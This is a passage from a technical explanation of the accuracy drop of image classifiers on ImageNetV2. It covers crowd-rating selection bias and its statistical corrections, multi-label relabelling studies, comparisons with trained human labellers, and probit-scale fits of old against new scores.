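| | 1,000 candidates | 1,000 validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Weak images | 800 | 200 |
| Clear images | 200 | 800 |
| Weak images with eight ticks | 35 | 9 |
| Clear images with eight ticks | 39 | 155 |
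| Average true selection frequency of images with eight ticks | 0.71 | 0.88 |

In this example, replacing a validation image that has a measured selection frequency of 0.8 with a random candidate that has the same measured value lowers the true selection frequency by 0.17 on average. There would be no average drop if the candidates had the same mix of weak and clear images as the validation set. The real pool was much worse than the validation set, since Recht and colleagues expected only about one candidate in ten to be usable.

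Engstrom and colleagues also considered a simpler source of bias, the five wide bins used for sampling. Within the lowest bin, for example, validation images might cluster around 0.15 and candidates around 0.1. They concluded that this had little effect on average, because the new and old sets had similar average readings.

### The two piles of coins

Engstrom and colleagues compare the matching to sorting coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. To find coins in pile B that match pile A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the ones from pile B that land heads each time. About one fair coin in 1,024 will pass. These coins have the same record as the coins in pile A, but in ten more flips they would land heads only about half the time.

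The first ten flips can't reveal the mistake, because every coin that passed has a perfect record. The ratings behind ImageNetV2 have the same limitation. The old images' average of 0.71 is a fair measurement, since nobody used the 2018 ratings to choose those images. The new images were chosen partly because of their ratings, so their average of 0.73 is too high, and only new ratings could show by how much.

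### How many weak images get through

Engstrom and colleagues calculated the effect exactly for a simplified case. They model true selection frequencies with Beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set the distribution's shape, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Selection frequencies in the raw pool follow $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$, while those of the validation images, which are higher on average, follow $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1, \beta)$. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the mean is 0.5 for the pool and 0.6 for the validation images.

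Each candidate gets ratings from $n$ workers, which produce a reading $\hat s$. The sampling rule accepts the candidate with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{p_{\text{old}}(\hat s)}{p_{\text{pool}}(\hat s)}$$

This ratio compares how common the reading is among validation images with how common it is in the pool. The rule is a smooth version of the bin-by-bin sampling used for ImageNetV2.

If readings were exact, the rule would reproduce the validation images' distribution perfectly. For these two curves, the ratio is proportional to the true selection frequency $s$, so an image that 90% of workers would tick should have 4.5 times the chance of one that 20% would tick. With noisy readings, the chance of acceptance is instead proportional to

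$$\frac{ns + \alpha}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

For ten workers and $\alpha = \beta = 2$, this is $(10s+2)/14$. The 90% image gets 0.79 instead of 0.9, and the 20% image gets 0.29 instead of 0.2. The 90% image now has only 2.75 times the chance of the 20% image.

Multiplying the pool's distribution by this chance gives the matched set, which is a mixture of what the sampler was aiming for and the raw pool:

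$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$$

With ten workers, the weights are 10/14 for the target and 4/14 for the raw pool. The matched set therefore has a mean true selection frequency of 0.571 rather than the target of 0.6.

| Workers per image | Share of target distribution | Share of raw pool | Mean true selection frequency |
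|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 44% | 0.556 |
| 10 | 71% | 29% | 0.571 |
| 40 | 91% | 9% | 0.591 |
| 100 | 96% | 4% | 0.596 |

Using more workers shrinks the bias, but no finite number removes it. The readings used for the matching would average 0.6 in every row, so the match would always look perfect. The real pool did not follow these curves. Engstrom and colleagues use the model only to show how the bias arises, and they needed new data to find its size.

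### Forty new ratings per image

The team returned to Mechanical Turk and collected 40 ratings for every image in ImageNetV2 and for ten original validation images per class. They used Recht and colleagues' published code, so the task looked the same. Each grid of 48 images held ten old images, ten new ones, 22 Flickr search results and six images from other classes to catch careless workers. Workers could not tell which images came from which test set.

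| Average selection frequency | Original validation set | ImageNetV2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, about 10 workers per image | 71% | 73% | +2 |
| New ratings, 40 workers per image | 85.2% | 80.7% | −4.5 |

The new set's small lead became a deficit of 4.5 points. Each new average has a margin of error of about 0.1 points, so chance cannot explain the reversal. The theory predicts a change in this direction.

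Both averages are also well above those from the first study, which means that the two rounds of ratings differ in more than the number of workers. Engstrom and colleagues had made several changes to improve the quality of the data:

- They paid at least 20 cents per grid instead of 10.
- They accepted only workers with an approval rate of 95% or more on earlier tasks. They cite a 2013 experiment by Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti in which 16.4% of workers without this qualification said that they had suffered a fatal heart attack, against 0.4% of those with it.
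- They shuffled the images separately for each worker.
- They never let a worker rate the same image twice, whereas 5.6% of the ratings in the first study involved such a repeat.

Their grids also held more good images than those in the first study, which may have led workers to select images more readily. None of these changes should favour one test set over the other, since every grid included images from both. Discarding suspicious workers widened the gap only from 4.5 to 4.6 points.

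### Checks on the original ratings

The new workers might have judged images differently from the old ones. To remove any difference in set-up, Engstrom and colleagues looked for the bias in the ratings that Recht and colleagues had collected.

They first varied the noise in the ratings by using five ratings per candidate and then ten. Each time, they reweighted the candidate pool to match the original validation images and estimated how well models would do on the result. The accuracy gap to the original validation set was about 14 points with five ratings and 12 with ten. Fewer ratings mean more noise, so a larger gap with five was expected. The gap was still shrinking at ten ratings, which suggests that more workers would have reduced it further.

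Next, they split each candidate's ratings in two. They repeated the matching with five ratings and held out the rest, which gave them a second measurement of the selected images without collecting new data. The selected images averaged 0.71 on the ratings used to choose them, the same as the original validation images, but only 0.69 on the held-out ratings.

In the last check, the team ran the same five-worker matching on a better pool, made up only of candidates that at least two of four workers had ticked in held-out ratings. If the matching worked, the choice of pool would make no difference. The two matched sets had almost the same average reading, within 0.2 points, but models scored about 3 points higher on the set from the better pool than on the other, where they scored 62%.

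These checks leave little doubt that the bias affected ImageNetV2, but they are weaker evidence of its size, because ten ratings per image are too few for the corrections described below. Engstrom and colleagues argue that the original ratings are at least compatible with a large correction. Reweighting the raw pool with ten of the original ratings cut its gap from 20.8 points to 12.2, while reweighting ImageNetV2 with ten of the new ratings cut its gap from 11.7 to 7.3. The comparison is rough, because the raw pool starts much further from the validation set and so has more to correct.

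### Splitting the drop

To turn lower ratings into lost accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues imagine a version of the new population $\mathcal{D}'$ with its images reweighted so that their true selection frequencies are distributed like those of the original validation images. Call this $\mathcal{D}'|s$, and write $A$ for a model's accuracy. As before, $S$ is the old test set and $S'$ the new one. The drop then splits into three parts:

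$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_{\mathcal{D}'|s})}_{\text{bias-corrected gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\mathcal{D}'|s} - A_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{selection gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\mathcal{D}'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

The selection gap is the accuracy that models lose because the new images have lower true selection frequencies than they should. The bias-corrected gap is what remains after removing that effect, and it can include both adaptive overfitting and any other difference between the two populations. Engstrom and colleagues treat sampling error as negligible. With 10,000 images, the usual margin of error is about one point either way, which is small compared with the 11.7-point drop but less so compared with the 3.6 points that remain after their correction.

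Calculating the reweighted accuracy takes two ingredients, a model's accuracy on new images at each level of selection frequency and the share of old images at each level:

$$A_{\mathcal{D}'|s} = \int_0^1 \Pr(\text{correct} \mid s)\; p_{\text{old}}(s)\, ds$$

Suppose a network gets 40% of weak new images right and 80% of clear ones. If 30% of the new images are weak, it scores 68%. If only 15% of the old images are weak, reweighting the new images to match raises the score to 74%, so the selection gap is 6 points. The real calculation is harder because nobody knows an image's true selection frequency, so the team estimated it in three ways.

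### Three estimates of what is left

**Direct reweighting** treats each image's reading from the 40 new ratings, which can be anything from 0 to 40 ticks, as its true value. For each reading, the team took a model's accuracy on the new images with that reading and weighted it by the share of old images with the same reading. This raised average accuracy on the new set by 6.0 points, leaving a gap of 5.7 points with the old set.

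This method corrects the mismatch that the first study's ratings hid. But it also matches statistics based on noisy ratings, so it has a weaker version of the original flaw. An image with 38 ticks out of 40 may have scored that high by chance, and the new set has more such images than the old. As a result, the measured accuracy gap shrinks as the number of new ratings per image rises, from 8.5 points with five ratings to 7.3 with ten and 5.7 with 40.

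**The jackknife** estimates where that sequence is heading. It is a standard statistical tool that recalculates an estimate with one observation left out, in this case one worker's rating, and averages the results over every choice of the one to leave out. If $\hat\theta_n$ is the estimate with all $n$ ratings and $\bar\theta_{n-1}$ is the average with one left out, the estimated bias is

$$(n-1)\left(\bar\theta_{n-1} - \hat\theta_n\right)$$

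If the bias is exactly $c/n$ for some constant $c$, leaving out one rating changes it to $c/(n-1)$. Multiplying the difference by $n-1$ gives $c/n$, the original bias. Subtracting the bias estimated this way reduced the remaining gap from 5.7 points to 4.6.

This correction works only to the extent that the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Engstrom and colleagues plotted their estimates against $1/n$ and found a nearly straight line, but accuracy rose slightly faster than that as workers were added, so they think 4.6 is still too high. The correction also relies on tiny differences, since removing one of 40 ratings changes the estimate by only about 0.03 points on average, and the formula multiplies that change by 39.

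**The parametric model** tries to avoid the noisy readings altogether. It has two steps:

1. For each test set, the team fitted a curve for the true selection frequencies, a mixture of three Beta distributions. They chose the curve that, after adding the random variation of 40 independent ratings, made the observed tick counts most likely.
2. For each classifier, they fitted a smooth curve (a cubic spline) for its accuracy at each true selection frequency, again allowing for the noise in the readings.

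They then calculated the integral above from the fitted curves. The average remaining gap was 3.6 ± 1.5 points, so the selection gap was 8.1 points.

| Method | Gap left (points) | What it corrects | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 ± 1.0 | | |
| Direct reweighting | 5.7 | Lower selection frequency, as the new ratings show it | 40 ratings give the true value |
| Jackknife | 4.6 | Also most of the noise in the 40 ratings | Bias shrinks like $1/n$ |
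| Parametric model | 3.6 ± 1.5 | Noise in the ratings, modelled directly | The fitted curves have the right shape |

The fitted curves could have the wrong shape, which is difficult to rule out with noisy ratings. The result was similar when the team used fewer than half of the ratings, and when they gave the curves more than four times as many parameters. But the three methods are not independent, because they all use the same 40 ratings per image and treat the workers as interchangeable. The direct reweighting depends least on modelling, and it already removes about half of the drop.

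A difference of 4.5 points in average ratings could account for an 8.1-point drop in accuracy, because the drop depends on the whole distribution of selection frequencies, and the averages can understate how much the distributions differ. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a study in which half of the workers never tick an image. That would halve the gap between the two averages, but the images would be just as hard and the correction to accuracy would be the same.

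### The slope after the correction

The correction also lowers the slope of the line relating new scores to old ones. Engstrom and colleagues tested more than a hundred published networks, and the uncorrected scores fell along a line with a slope of 1.13 ± 0.05, close to the 1.11 in the first study. The corrected scores still lie along a line, but its slope is 1.01 ± 0.09. Weaker networks gained more from the correction. Judging by the change in slope, a network with 65% accuracy on the old images gained about 2.4 percentage points more than one with 85%.

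This weakens the diminishing-returns argument, which treated a slope above 1 as evidence against overfitting that grew from one generation of models to the next. The corrected interval for the slope runs from 0.92 to 1.10. At the lower end, a 26.4-point lead on the old images, the size of PNASNet's lead over AlexNet, would shrink to 24.3 points on comparable new ones, so overfitting could have inflated the better model's old score by about two points more than the weaker model's. The central estimate still shows no such growth. But the data no longer support the stronger claim that better models improved more on the new images than on the old ones.

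The same correction also limits how much of the drop overfitting could explain. Without it, adaptive overfitting could in principle have caused the whole drop of 11.7 points. If the new images are no easier than the old population once their selection frequencies match, adaptive overfitting can account for no more than the bias-corrected gap, which is about 5 points at the top of its margin of error. Its actual share is probably smaller, because other differences between the images likely explain some of that gap.

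### What the correction leaves out

Engstrom and colleagues name two sources of bias that they did not model, and both would probably make the remaining gap smaller still.

Variation between workers is one source of noise that the calculations leave out. They treat each rating as an independent draw that depends only on the image, but some workers tick more images than others do, whatever they are shown. If an image happened to be shown to several generous workers, the share who ticked it would be too high. The true noise is therefore larger than the model allows for, and the bias presumably is too.

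Workers' standards may also have changed. Suppose workers in 2011 tended to reject photographs in which the object was small, and workers in 2018 did not. Both groups approved the original validation images, but only the 2018 workers screened the new ones. The original images would therefore be better on average by the 2011 standard, and models should find them easier. More ratings from present-day workers would not correct this, because researchers can't ask the 2011 workers again.

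Selection frequency is also an incomplete measure of how hard an image is for a network. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) compares each class's selection frequency with a ResNet-50's accuracy on it, and finds that classes with higher selection frequency usually, but not always, have higher accuracy. Every worker may say that a photograph of a crowded desk contains a mouse, but a network that must choose one label may predict "keyboard". Even exact matching on selection frequency would not ensure that the two test sets contain the same number of such pictures.

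Networks also lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set whose images were not sampled by crowd ratings. A rebuilt test set can therefore become harder for reasons other than noise in crowd ratings, some of which may have affected ImageNetV2 too.

### What "explained" means here

Engstrom and colleagues explain how most of the extra difficulty arose and estimate what models would have scored without it. Their analysis doesn't raise any model's score on the actual ImageNetV2 images, which are still harder than the old ones.

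In the first section's terms, the selection gap is part of the distribution gap. The result therefore supports the leading hypothesis of Recht and colleagues, but it corrects their belief that the new images were at least as clear as the old ones.

Networks did worse on new images than on old ones with the same ratings, which was puzzling if the ratings were accurate. Some of that gap is expected if the new images' true selection frequencies were lower than measured. Noise would also help explain why a new test set seemed to need much higher ratings than the old one to be equally easy. Requiring higher ratings selects more images that were rated too high by chance, so TopImages, which had the highest ratings, should have the most inflated average.

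Whether the selection gap counts against the models depends on what one wants from them. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models on seven collections of unaltered images, including ImageNetV2. Three of them, Recht, Schmidt and Shankar, had helped build ImageNetV2 and continued to treat the drop in accuracy as a weakness of the models. The paper's main text does not discuss noise in the ratings. The team argues that an ideal classifier should score about equally on the original test set and ImageNetV2, because people have checked the labels in both and can classify both equally well.

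Their evidence about people comes from *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), in which five trained labellers each had scores on the two sets within a point of each other. On this view, it doesn't matter why the new images are harder for networks, because they are no harder for a careful person. The same experiment also gives a small sign that the new images take people slightly more effort, even if they don't make them less accurate. The labellers typically needed no more than a minute for 756 of about 1,000 old images and 714 of about 1,000 new ones. The difference is only just larger than chance would produce, but it fits the new images' lower crowd ratings.

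Later papers have followed both readings. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) reports the corrected drop of 3.6 points alongside the original one. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) keeps equal accuracy as the ideal, so a model with 75% on ImageNet should also get 75% on ImageNetV2, because people can do equally well on both.

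*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to a different cause, a larger share of images with several correct labels in ImageNetV2. This effect could overlap with the selection gap if workers more often miss the named object in a crowded picture. If they tick such pictures as readily as any other, as in the example of the desk, the extra labels would instead account for some of the 3.6 points that remain after the correction. The two shares can't be added together until someone measures both on the same images.

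## Are correct answers marked wrong, and do people also do worse?

Top-1 accuracy counts some correct answers as wrong, because each image has one recorded label and many images show several things. This happens on both test sets, probably somewhat more often on ImageNetV2. But when one team credited every correct answer by the same rules on both sets, models still scored 5 to 8 percentage points lower on the new images, while trained people who labelled the same images scored less than one point lower.

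### One label for a crowded picture

Shankar and colleagues show a photograph labeled "desk" that also contains a screen, a monitor and a coffee mug, all of which are ImageNet classes. Top-1 accuracy counts "coffee mug" as a mistake here, just as it counted "apple" as a mistake for the strawberry picture in the first section. Another of their examples is labeled "picket fence", but the fence is in the background, behind a groom, a gown and a bow tie, which are also classes.

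The recorded label often reflects how someone found the picture more than what stands out in it. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole original validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, and note that the label typically comes from the search query. Crowd workers then had to confirm only that the object was somewhere in the picture, so a fence in the background was enough for them to accept the label "fence".

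The same problem can occur with a single object when classes overlap, as "Indian elephant" and "tusker" do. Other pictures are ambiguous, such as a photograph of a shore that may not show enough to tell "lakeshore" from "seashore".

Pictures like these lower top-1 scores on both test sets. They can explain a drop only if the new set has more of them, or if models handle them worse there. To see how large the effect could be, imagine a classifier that recognises every object perfectly but has to guess which one is on record. If a share $q$ of the images show two equally likely objects, it gets half of those wrong, and its top-1 accuracy is

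$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

| Images with two valid labels, old set and new set | Accuracy on old set | Accuracy on new set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0% and 34.4% | 85.0% | 82.8% | 2.2 |
| 16% and 48% | 92% | 76% | 16 |

Both pairs of percentages come from published counts of multi-label images, which the next sections describe. Extra labels could account for only a small part of the average 11.8-point loss under the first pair, but for all of it under the second.

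The coin-toss assumption overstates the loss of accuracy in both rows. Volkov and colleagues found more than one valid label on a third of the original validation images, which would limit the hypothetical classifier to about 83%. But EVA-02, a strong recent network, scores 91.3% against the original labels. Networks can evidently guess which of several objects in an image was labeled, presumably because the training images were labeled in the same way.

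### Reviewing every answer the models gave

Shankar and colleagues checked the models' answers instead of trying to list everything in each picture. They collected the first guesses that 72 networks, published from 2012 to 2018, made on 20,000 original validation images and 20,683 images from the three ImageNetV2 sets. That produced 182,597 different answers, about 4.5 per image. Three of the researchers spent three months sorting them into correct and incorrect.

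They first had to learn the classes, 118 of which are dog breeds. The team wrote a 400-page labelling guide, and a dog competition judge with 20 years of experience helped with the hardest breeds.

**Multi-label accuracy** is the share of images on which a model's first guess is any of the correct labels. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) follows the team's recommendations for calculating it. The paper leaves out images with problems, counts an answer as correct if the reviewers marked it "unclear", calculates the accuracy for each class, and averages over the classes.

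The reviewers found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the original validation images, and those images had 2.3 correct labels on average. For the typical model, multi-label accuracy was 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5. Top-5 accuracy is too generous because five guesses can cover a whole group of similar classes. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a model that recognises turtles but can't tell the kinds apart can list all five and be right on every turtle image.

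Crediting every correct answer shrank the drop, but all the models in the study still lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2. ResNet-50 fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, a gap of 8.4 points before rounding, compared with a 12.8-point drop in its top-1 accuracy in the original experiment. The best network, a version of ResNeXt first trained on a billion Instagram pictures, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

These gaps are smaller partly because the scores are higher. The Instagram-trained network misclassified 4.5% of the old images and 10.4% of the new ones, so its error rate more than doubled, whereas PNASNet's top-1 error rose by about 60% in the original experiment. The more generous scoring removed many false mistakes from both sets, and the remaining mistakes were split even less evenly between them.

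The same project also counted multi-label images in both sets. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project's supplement puts the share at 30.0% for the original validation images and 34.4% for ImageNetV2, based on samples of 1,000 images. The original set's figure is well above the earlier 18.2%, probably because the team had checked the images more thoroughly. By the final review of 2,000 images, the researchers knew the classes much better. They judged people's answers as well as the models' and added labels to 531 images.

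The 4.4-point difference between the two sets is barely larger than chance would produce in samples of that size. It may also be slightly overstated, because the reviewers judged only the answers somebody had given, and models give more varied answers to harder images. A harder test set would therefore give the reviewers more answers to approve.

### The claim that the drop mostly disappears

A group at Ghent University reached a very different count. Anzaku, Hong and colleagues relabelled the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2 in four steps:

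1. EVA-02 suggested 20 labels for each image.
2. Two of fourteen annotators looked at each image and ticked every suggestion that applied.
3. The team picked out the images on which the two disagreed, or on which they had left out the recorded label. There were 6,425 of these.
4. Five more experienced annotators corrected them.

Annotators gave two or more labels to 47.88% of the images and found no valid label for 1.29%. Networks had lower top-1 accuracy on images with more labels, which would be expected if they were naming objects that were in the image but not recorded as its label.

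Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Re-assessing ImageNet*, a paper later retitled *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, set these labels against an existing set for the original validation images. That set, called ReaL for "reassessed labels", dates from 2020. The counts are far apart:

| Number of valid labels | Original validation set (ReaL labels) | ImageNetV2 (Ghent labels) |
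|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,394 | 5,083 |
| 2 | 5,408 | 2,385 |
| 3 | 1,319 | 1,306 |
| 4 | 411 | 628 |
| 5 | 161 | 237 |
| More than 5 | 144 | 232 |
| **Share with more than one** | **about 16%** | **about 48%** |

The team then tested 315 trained networks from a public library, the 100 most accurate and 215 chosen at random from the rest. They scored each network in three ways, including top-1 accuracy and ReaL accuracy, which, like multi-label accuracy, counts the first guess as correct if it matches any valid label.

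Their third measure, which was new, compared an image's $k$ valid labels with the network's $k$ highest-scoring classes. Suppose a photograph shows a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, its recorded label is "desk", and a network's first five guesses are keyboard, monitor, mouse, desk and laptop.

| Measure | Guesses that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | keyboard | Wrong, because "desk" is on record |
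| Top-5 accuracy | all five | Right |
| ReaL or multi-label accuracy | keyboard | Right |
| Variable top-k | keyboard, monitor, mouse | Two of the three labels found |

To get a single score, the team averaged each network's results separately for images with one, two, three, four and five labels, then took the unweighted average of those five averages.

Across the 315 networks, the gap between old and new images was 6 to 14 points in top-1 accuracy, 0 to 11 in ReaL accuracy and 0 to 6 in the new measure. These figures do not fully support the paper's conclusion that networks on average "perform equally well or even better" on ImageNetV2. An 11-point loss in ReaL accuracy is hardly equal performance, and the new measure does not provide the information needed to judge the claim.

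Variable top-k tells the network how many labels to give. Outside a test, a model would have to determine this without help, including whether to label a mug at the edge of a desk. Anzaku and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer the method only as a way to evaluate models. Still, the method does not count the mistakes a network would make by giving too few or too many labels.

The weighting is a bigger problem, because the 161 original images with five labels count for as much as the 39,394 with one. A third of one percent of the images therefore determines a fifth of the old score, and the average is a poor measure of how a network does on a typical photograph.

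The formula as printed also doesn't match the reported scores. It checks all 1,000 classes for every image and gives credit for each class on which the guesses and the labels agree, including the hundreds that both leave out. A network that got all five guesses wrong on a five-label image would disagree with the labels on only ten classes and score 99%. The paper reports scores of 67% to 75% for its best networks on a related test, so the team must have calculated something else, most likely the share of an image's labels that the network found.

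The most direct test of the explanation would use only images with one valid label. If extra labels caused the drop, networks should do equally well on the old and new ones. Anzaku and colleagues describe the results for old and new images as similar at each label count. They report a higher median ReaL accuracy on the new set for images with more than two labels, which implies that the new set had no such lead for images with one or two. Images with one or two labels make up three-quarters of the new images that have a label.

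### Two answer keys

The two teams' conclusions conflict more than their measurements do. ReaL accuracy and multi-label accuracy follow the same rule, and the 5 to 8 points that Shankar and colleagues found fall within the 0 to 11 that Anzaku and colleagues found with a much wider range of networks. Variable top-k instead measures the ability to list everything in a picture.

That ability is only loosely related to top-1 accuracy. In another experiment, Anzaku and colleagues cut objects out of the original validation images and pasted two to nine of them on a black background. One network that ranked 81st by top-1 accuracy on the original images ranked tenth at naming the pasted objects. A network could do equally well on the old and new images by this standard and still pick the right class less often for the new ones.

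The disagreement is over how many images in each set have several labels. The Ghent comparison has a weakness here, because different people labelled its two sets in different ways. For the original images, an ensemble of models had suggested eight labels per image. For ImageNetV2, a newer and stronger network suggested 20. Annotators could only tick labels that had been suggested, so the longer list would produce more labels even for identical photographs.

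Volkov and colleagues' work shows how much the method matters. They list the share of multi-label images that five different projects found in the same original validation set:

| Relabelling project | Images with more than one label |
|---|---|
| A 2021 study of label errors | 11.0% |
| ReaL | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 18.3% |
| ImageNetMultiLabel | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 33.3% |

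The share triples from 16% to 48% across the rows, although the photographs are the same. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to an early instruction to label everything visible, which they later dropped because the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. Some of the increase therefore probably comes from the annotators' instructions and tools. When one team used the same method on both sets, the difference was 4.4 points.

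The longer label lists also make it easier to score well on ReaL accuracy on ImageNetV2, where each labelled image has about 1.9 acceptable answers on average, against 1.2 in the original validation set. This is fair if the new pictures contain more objects. If the annotators simply found more objects in them, the gap shrinks only because the new answer key is more lenient. The key may also favour the networks, because EVA-02's ranking decided which labels annotators saw first, and networks trained on the same images tend to make similar guesses.

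For these reasons, the work of Shankar and colleagues is the better guide to how much of the drop remains after crediting correct answers. Their answer key also misses some correct answers, though. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) adopted their labelling method and had a panel of experts review the remaining mistakes of a few top models. Nearly half were correct answers that nobody had yet approved, while the reviewers found 40% obviously wrong. According to Anzaku and colleagues, the review covered parts of both test sets. If unapproved correct answers are more common on the new images, a fuller review would further reduce the remaining drop of 5 to 8 points.

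Plain labelling errors are another way to lose points for a right answer. Volkov and colleagues estimated their number in ImageNetV2 with two models, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and SigLIP2-g, which matches pictures with text. They kept only the images on which the two models gave the same answer. On the original validation set, that shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time by the team's corrected labels. On ImageNetV2, it differed from the recorded label on 11.15% of 6,801 images. Assuming that the models err equally often on both sets, the team put the excess down to bad labels:

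$$(0.1115 - 0.0474) \times 6{,}801 \approx 436$$

They call this a lower bound, but the assumption behind it is the point in dispute. If the new images are harder for models, the two models will share more mistakes on them, and the estimate will count those mistakes as faulty labels. The corrected labels for the old set also allow several answers per image, while ImageNetV2 allows only one, so both models probably named a second object in some of the 436 images. Even if all 436 labels are wrong, correcting them could raise a model's score by at most 4.4 points.

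### Trained people on both sets

If the new photographs were harder for everyone, people should lose accuracy on them too. Shankar and colleagues tested this on five of their own team, A to E. The five trained on original validation images that the test did not use, with practice sessions on groups of easily confused classes such as terriers, monkeys and electric rays. They then labelled 2,000 images in random order, half from each set, over 28 days. They could consult their labelling guide and 100 training images per class, and took a median of 26 seconds per image.

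The table gives multi-label accuracy in percent. The last column repeats the comparison for images that took people a median of a minute or less to label. AdvProp is a 2019 network trained on both normal and deliberately distorted pictures.

| | Original validation set | ImageNetV2 | Gap (points) | Gap on quickly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
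| Instagram-trained ResNeXt | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

People lost about half a point of accuracy on average. With around 1,000 images in each sample, chance could move that figure by roughly two points either way. The new images may therefore be slightly harder for people, but a loss as large as the networks' is very unlikely.

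All five labellers were among the paper's six authors, and four of the six had built ImageNetV2, so at least three labellers had helped choose the new photographs. The review had removed pictures that looked unclear to them, which could make ImageNetV2 unusually easy for these labellers. The team took two precautions. A, B and C, who had sorted the models' answers, did not look at the data for six months before training, and D and E had never seen the test images. D and E lost 0.9 and 0.7 points, about as much as A and B, so familiarity does not seem to explain the result. But neither precaution could change the fact that D and E were also labelling photographs that careful reviewers had already found recognisable.

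The labellers also judged which answers were correct. To limit bias, they could not see their own answers during the final review, and the team mixed in random model predictions so that every image had both human and model answers to check. A misconception shared by all five would still count as correct, but it would raise their scores on both test sets and so have little effect on the gap.

People and networks also fail on different pictures. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks got the same 27 wrong, and 19 of those showed objects, such as a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Only two images, both of dogs, were in both groups. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the five people scored between 96.7% and 99.8% on the new images, and the best network scored 89.1%. A change in the photographs can therefore make them harder for networks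 while barely affecting people's accuracy.

### Time as a measure of difficulty

The labellers needed more than a minute for slightly more of the new images than of the old ones, but these slow images account for only part of the networks' drop in accuracy. On the images labelled within a minute, the gap between the old and new sets is smaller by about a third for the two better networks and by about a seventh for ResNet-50. Most of the loss is therefore on photographs that people named within a minute, usually correctly.

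Labelling time, however, is a rough measure of how hard an object is to see. The longest an image took was 40 minutes, and people spend much of that kind of time telling one breed or species from a close relative, with the guide and the training pictures open. Small, half-hidden or oddly lit objects might slow a person by a fraction of a second, which would not show up in these figures.

Shankar and colleagues leave open whether people with less training would also do equally well on both sets. Labeling CIFAR-10 images takes almost no training, because anyone can tell a truck from a cat. In the small experiment mentioned earlier, Recht and colleagues had nine students label the hardest 5% of each test set, and the students did no worse on the new images. A difference in difficulty ought to be easiest to see among the hardest images, but 5% of the new set is only about 100 images, so the students'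 average could miss a difference of several points.

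## Why do old and new scores lie on one line?

The scores probably lie on one line because the same images tend to be hard for all the networks, and ImageNetV2 has more of those images. A simple model by Recht and colleagues shows how harder images alone could produce the line. The model also weakens their argument that a slope above 1 is evidence against overfitting to the old test set, because harder images would push the slope above 1 with or without overfitting.

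### The limits of a line in percentages

The line fitted to the convolutional networks can't hold over the whole range of accuracy. For a model with 100% on the original validation set, it gives

$$1.11 \times 100 - 20.2 = 90.8\%$$

on ImageNetV2. That could be right only if about one new label in eleven were wrong or open to dispute. At the other end, the line gives a negative accuracy to any model that scores below 18.2% on the old images, which is impossible.

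A straight line is an awkward fit for accuracy because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, while a line has no such limits. Also, going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% reduces it by only 2%, yet both steps have the same length on an ordinary axis.

### The probit scale

The **probit scale** stretches the range between 0% and 100% accuracy over the whole number line. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below $z$. The probit of an accuracy $\alpha$, written $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, is the $z$ for which $\Phi(z) = \alpha$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the step from 84.1% to 97.7% is as long as the step from 50% to 84.1%.

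On this scale, Recht and colleagues found that one straight line describes all 67 models, whose old accuracies run from 21% to 83%:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{old}}) + v$$

Here $u$ is the slope and $v$ the offset. Two models are enough to show how well this works. The line through AlexNet and PNASNet has $u \approx 0.94$ and $v \approx -0.305$. The table compares its predictions with those of the percentage line, which Recht and colleagues fitted to all 64 convolutional networks.

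| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Percentage line | Probit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | (used for the line) |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 | (used for the line) |
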